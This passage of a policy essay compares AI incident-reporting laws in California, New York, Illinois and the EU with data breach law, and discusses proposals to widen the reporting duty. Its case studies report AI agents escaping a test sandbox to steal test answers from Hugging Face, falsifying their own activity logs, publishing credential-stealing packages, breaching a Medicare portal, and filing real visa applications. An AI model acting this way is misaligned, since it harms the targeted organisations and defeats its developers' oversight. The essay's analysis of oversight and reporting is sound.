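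The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents to the office too, but it does not have to review what they send.

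Business groups objected that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses this by allowing amended reports, much as the GDPR allows information to be provided in phases. The groups also called the penalty excessive, although lawmakers had already cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from a large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue, compared with at least 3 percent under Article 55. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the act if they fail to.

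The compute threshold also limits the duty, because developers need not report incidents involving an equally dangerous model built with fewer than 10^26 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had advised against using training compute alone, partly because improvements in algorithms would require frequent updates to the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

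### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The replacement text in *A. 9449* copies California's four categories almost word for word.

New York's law differs most from California's in its reporting deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because of the second trigger, a developer can't postpone the deadline by never reaching a formal conclusion. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 53 does not define discovery. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

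In New York, reports go to a new specialist office in the Department of Financial Services. Fees on large frontier developers fund the office. California added the work to an agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version that passed in June 2025.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three states' laws as an apparently intentional set. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, describes the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident as close to the other two. The state's emergency management agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general. Unlike the other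 two states, Illinois also requires an annual audit of large developers by an independent third party. The audit could help with reporting, because a developer is less likely to hide an incident if an outsider will later examine its safety practices.

The table compares the main reporting duties.

| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Incident that could severely disrupt services or damage others | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | National authority or response team |
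| CIRCIA, once its rule applies | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | CISA |
| SEC rule | Material cyber incident | Four business days from finding it material | Investors and the public |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15, 10 or 2 days from awareness | National market surveillance authority |
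| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; another authority if danger is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Department of Financial Services; another authority if danger is imminent |

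If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model from a listed American company and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to the state offices responsible for AI safety in California and New York, because the first category requires death or injury. It would have to tell the EU's AI Office within five days if it had signed the European code and the model was on the EU market. If it judged the theft material, it would also have to tell investors within four business days.

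### No general duty in federal law

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents. The White House's AI task force has demanded immediate disclosure from developers, but such a demand does not specify what triggers a report or set a penalty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Congress has been less willing to block the states. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove provisions that would have stopped them from regulating AI.

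Members of Congress have since made three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which makes them the kind of federal minimum that consumer groups sought in the breach debates.

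The state laws already allow for a federal reporting system. California and New York can each designate a federal rule at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer that follows that rule satisfies the state duty. New York requires the developer to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). California does not, so its emergency office could stop receiving reports directly from developers that follow the federal rule.

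### What the AI laws borrowed

There is little evidence that lawmakers copied breach law, though the similarities are easy to see. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report as influences. It does not cite breach law, although the same committee had considered a 45-day deadline for breach notices in 2019. In a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors traced the reporting duty to the working group's recommendation. Senator Scott Wiener's press release on the July 2025 amendments, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, also credits the working group.

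The working group drew mainly on safety reporting. Its examples include aircraft incidents, vehicle defects, reactions to vaccines and the cyber incidents that companies report to CISA. It cites breach law in a footnote, noting that California has amended its statute several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats emerged. The footnote supports the point that a reporting law can begin with a narrow trigger and widen it later. It does not present SB 1386 as a model for who should receive the reports.

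This is the clearest documented link between the two bodies of law, but SB 53 follows the advice only in part. The law starts with a narrow reporting trigger, but no agency can widen it. The Department of Technology's annual review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

The 72-hour deadline is weaker evidence of borrowing from data breach law. It appears in the GDPR, NIS2, CIRCIA, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. New York's wording in the RAISE Act about "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" closely follows SB 1047, which shows that it drew on the vetoed bill. Where SB 1047's drafters found the number is unclear, because by 2024 it was common enough in cyber law that they need not have taken it from the GDPR.

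Europe's deadlines probably have a different source, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days for a death and two days for a serious threat to public health. Article 73 uses the same three deadlines and similar language about causal links, which places it in the tradition of product safety.

### Reports that go to an office

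The AI reporting requirements differ from SB 1386 most in who receives the report. SB 1386 requires notice to the people affected by a breach, but none of the AI requirements makes a developer notify the people harmed by an incident. The reports go to a government office, and in California and New York they are exempt from public records law. The reason given in SB 53 is that disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident".

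That concern is reasonable, because a report might describe a weakness that other attackers could use before the developer fixed it. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid, which matters because compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes. But the group also suggested safe harbours, which protect those who report from some of the consequences. SB 53 keeps the reports from the public but does not limit how the Attorney General may use them against the developer, so it lacks the protection that Congress wrote into CIRCIA.

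When reports are secret, someone injured in an AI incident may know about the injury but not that a model contributed to it, much like the German visitor in Cambridge whose bank would have blamed him for the withdrawals. SB 1386 gave customers a notification letter and the right to sue if a company broke the law. New York's act creates no right for individuals to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalty for a missing report. If nobody outside government sees the report, publicity can't shame a careless developer the way economists in 2008 hoped it would.

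The RAISE Act allows New York's new office to share incident reports with other government bodies at its discretion, and the reports remain exempt from public disclosure after they are shared, although the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the act as expanding access to them. The public will see at most annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, in which the offices must combine the incidents and remove identifying details. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it concerns, so the offices will have reason to keep it vague.

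*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Government can use confidential reports for this if developers file enough of them. Other developers benefit less. The working group had suggested letting agencies share anonymised findings with companies that could benefit from them. SB 53 lets officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention other developers. A company whose model shares a reported flaw may have to wait for the annual summary, which may not describe the flaw.

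## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the limits of the comparison

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed a serious breach of its systems and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued that OpenAI might have had no duty to disclose the incident. In Europe, the law probably did require a report, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, doubted that it would cover future cases.

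OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI intended the agents to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers, apparently without any person telling them to. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

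### Whether California's law applied

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or damage on a scale that the breach did not approach. That leaves the fourth, which applies only if all of these are true:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
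3. It did so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the deception element was arguable. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating OpenAI. But the agents may have been using every available means to finish the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they had done. Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. According to Bastians and Herbosch, some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity.

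The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply to OpenAI, which was measuring hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as is known, it was not trying to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The main obstacle is SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The breach hurt nobody and fell far short of that. An agent that can hack a company unaided is more dangerous than one that can't, but Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability raise the potential for harm in the same general way. However, the breach did involve an autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, two of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. The law does not specify how much evidence of either makes an increase in risk "material".

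LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that public data does not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded SB 53's compute threshold.

California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Senator Scott Wiener said Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead.

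### Why the next case may not be reportable in Europe

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

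Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI had to report under the AI Act, but their conclusion depends on a generous reading of the Act and on some luck. It therefore doesn't show that the European reporting duty works.

The act's drafters wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific use, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Only one of the four harms it lists, serious harm to property, could plausibly fit the breach, and the act appears to mean physical property. If so, OpenAI had no serious incident to report.

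The European Commission's guidelines get around this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as does the code of practice, which OpenAI signed. Neither binds a court, and both could be read as covering attacks on a model rather than attacks by one. Bastians and Herbosch reply that the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the Commission must have had a model as the attacker in mind.

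Whether the act covered the incident depended partly on luck, because it generally applies only to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage. But OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue that this model's involvement brought the whole incident within the act. Had the internal model acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the act did not apply. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes a test environment and affects real systems.

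In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

### Incidents disclosed at the company's discretion

Companies chose when and how to disclose other incidents in 2026. When OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. Fischer and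 Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

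Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Phased reporting, which both the GDPR and SB 53 allow, would address this delay, but only for incidents the law covers.

### How an AI incident differs from a data breach

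SB 1386 requires notice of a data breach whether or not anyone has misused the stolen data. The nearest AI equivalent is the theft of a model's weights, which SB 53 requires to be reported only if the theft has led to death or injury. Under a similar rule for data breaches, the Teale data centre would have had to warn California's state employees only after a thief had used their payroll records to defraud one of them.

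The two kinds of law also differ in who must report. Data breach laws put the duty on the organisation that lost the data. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems, but OpenAI knew whose agents had done it and what they were for. A victim may never learn that an attack came from a developer's test unless the developer says so. The closest equivalent of the letter SB 1386 requires would be a notice from the developer to the company whose systems its model entered, and none of the AI laws requires one.

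AI incidents often have no affected individuals to notify. If a developer discovers before release that a model falsifies its own logs, the finding could matter to many people later, but the model has not yet harmed any of them. Reporting to a government office makes sense in such cases, and the argument for notifying individuals, which was central to SB 1386, does not apply.

Deadlines are also harder to meet for AI incidents. A company with good logs can often tell whether an intruder took a file, but it needs much more information to tell whether a model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders needed to know about the breach, including how difficult the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an outside investigation on August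 26, which was 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. California allows 15 days for a report, and New York will allow 72 hours.

A developer must have reason to think that an incident qualifies before sending even a short first report. Arnold and Llerena object that this trigger requires the developer to already have the information that the report is meant to produce.

### Hazards, near misses and harm events

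In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries where accidents can be serious, and defined terms for the stages that lead to harm. A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to an incident. A situation occurs when the system meets an outside environment in which the hazard matters. An incident is an event that either caused harm (a harm event) or could have but did not (a near miss).

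A model that will break rules to get the answers to a test is a hazard, and giving it a route to the internet creates a situation. If the model tries to enter another company's server and fails, that is a near miss. If it gets in and the company has to spend money on repairs, that is a harm event. The Hugging Face breach was therefore a harm event, while the visa applications look more like a near miss. California's definition leaves out most near misses and many harm events.

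Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, a law that requires reports only after serious harm will miss nearly all the evidence about how that harm comes about.

Whether to collect near misses depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim separate safety learning, which means finding causes and preventing repeats, from accountability, which means holding someone responsible for past harm. People describe their own mistakes candidly when their reports can't be used to punish them, so learning systems tend to be voluntary and non-punitive, and an agency without regulatory powers often runs them. Accountability systems require a regulator, a legal duty and penalties, and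 usually cover only severe harm. Few systems achieve both goals, because the prospect of a fine discourages the reports that a learning system needs. Wei and Heim suggest that governments pursuing both may need separate systems.

SB 53 mixes the two, since its reports are confidential but the Attorney General can still use them against the developer.

### Aviation's alternative and the public databases

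The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers can report problems voluntarily to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports, which have revealed hazards that were not found through other sources.

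The FAA's voluntary reporting programme, which NASA runs, is hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Trade unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. The close relationship between regulator and industry works in aviation, but it could let AI companies capture their regulator.

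AI already has another kind of voluntary reporting. Anyone can submit an alleged incident to the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, which screens submissions and publishes the ones it accepts. This works for harm that people outside the company can see, such as fraud using a faked video, but it is much less likely to catch an event inside a laboratory. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the detail needed to work out causes and have little support from companies. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society.

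In 2024 Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a hybrid scheme combining mandatory and voluntary reports. Wei and Heim describe it as "federated", with government, industry and non-profits using one reporting standard, so that an official could compare a developer's report with a user's complaint about the same model. The mandatory part matters because a common standard would not by itself make developers submit anything.

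A single point of contact would help too. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and forwards each to the right agency. If AI had a similar center, a company would have less excuse for sending news of a breach to a public inbox.

### Proposals to widen the duty

California has begun to reconsider its definition of a critical safety incident. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on September 18, told officials to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers recent loss-of-control incidents. The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have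 to enact them. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also identifies the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap in the law.

The most detailed proposal, from LawAI, would bring SB 53 closer to SB 1386 in one respect. A developer would have to report certain observable events whether or not harm followed, without having to judge whether they showed increased catastrophic risk. These events include theft of unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories of reportable events by regulation, compel records and testimony, and warn other developers that share a vulnerability.

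LawAI would add near misses and any other incident that the developer considers important to public safety, public health or national security. The last category would be hard to enforce because a state would have to prove what the developer believed.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published the same day as Newsom's order, also recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It puts more weight on what happens after a report. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data and plan repairs. Officials would check that the repairs were made and share the lessons across the industry.

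OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting and, according to Bastians and Herbosch, has published a framework that suggests it is willing to share information voluntarily. Common standards would reduce confusion over what counts as an incident. A voluntary promise would help less, because a company can change its mind when an incident is embarrassing or a competitor stays silent.

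These proposals all concentrate on large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Frontier developers might not see such an attack, so a reporting duty that applied only to them could miss it.

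### The case for a narrow trigger

A wider duty could produce more reports than anyone can read. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every circumvention of a control, as LawAI's wording suggests, a developer running many tests might file constantly, and officials might overlook the few cases that mattered. Breach law may have had a similar problem with letters about trivial breaches.

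Vague reporting thresholds are a poor way to limit the number of reports. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers used unclear rules on safety defects to avoid giving documents to the federal road safety regulator. One carmaker denied that certain problems were safety-related and later recalled vehicles for them. A short list of defined events would give companies less room to do this, provided the list set a minimum level of seriousness.

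Reports also take time that an incident team may need to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena answer that the existing laws require so little detail that a broad trigger would place little burden on developers. That is true of SB 53's short form, but much less true of the investigations and quarterly risk reports that LawAI wants. Arnold and Llerena would keep narrow categories for the more demanding disclosures, allow a simple notice while a company is still responding, and let many events go into periodic reports. They would let reports on cases like the Hugging Face breach wait.

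Companies also worry about trade secrets, and describing an unfixed weakness can help an attacker. Arnold and Llerena want clear rules on confidentiality and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Those measures make it safer for companies to be candid but weaken accountability somewhat, because officials cannot ask a company what went wrong if they don't know which company had the incident.

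The most serious objection is that a company that tests less will find fewer incidents to report. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their capabilities. The mutual fund industry raised a similar objection about intrusion monitoring in 2002, and SB 1386 never addressed it. LawAI's proposal would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and Arnold and Llerena's would set minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company could not avoid reporting by looking less carefully.

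GovAI also proposes testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. The EU does not go that far. Under its code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still be fined over the incident. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach and may now face formal proceedings over it. Other developers are likely to consider this when deciding whether to report a near miss that nobody outside the company has seen.
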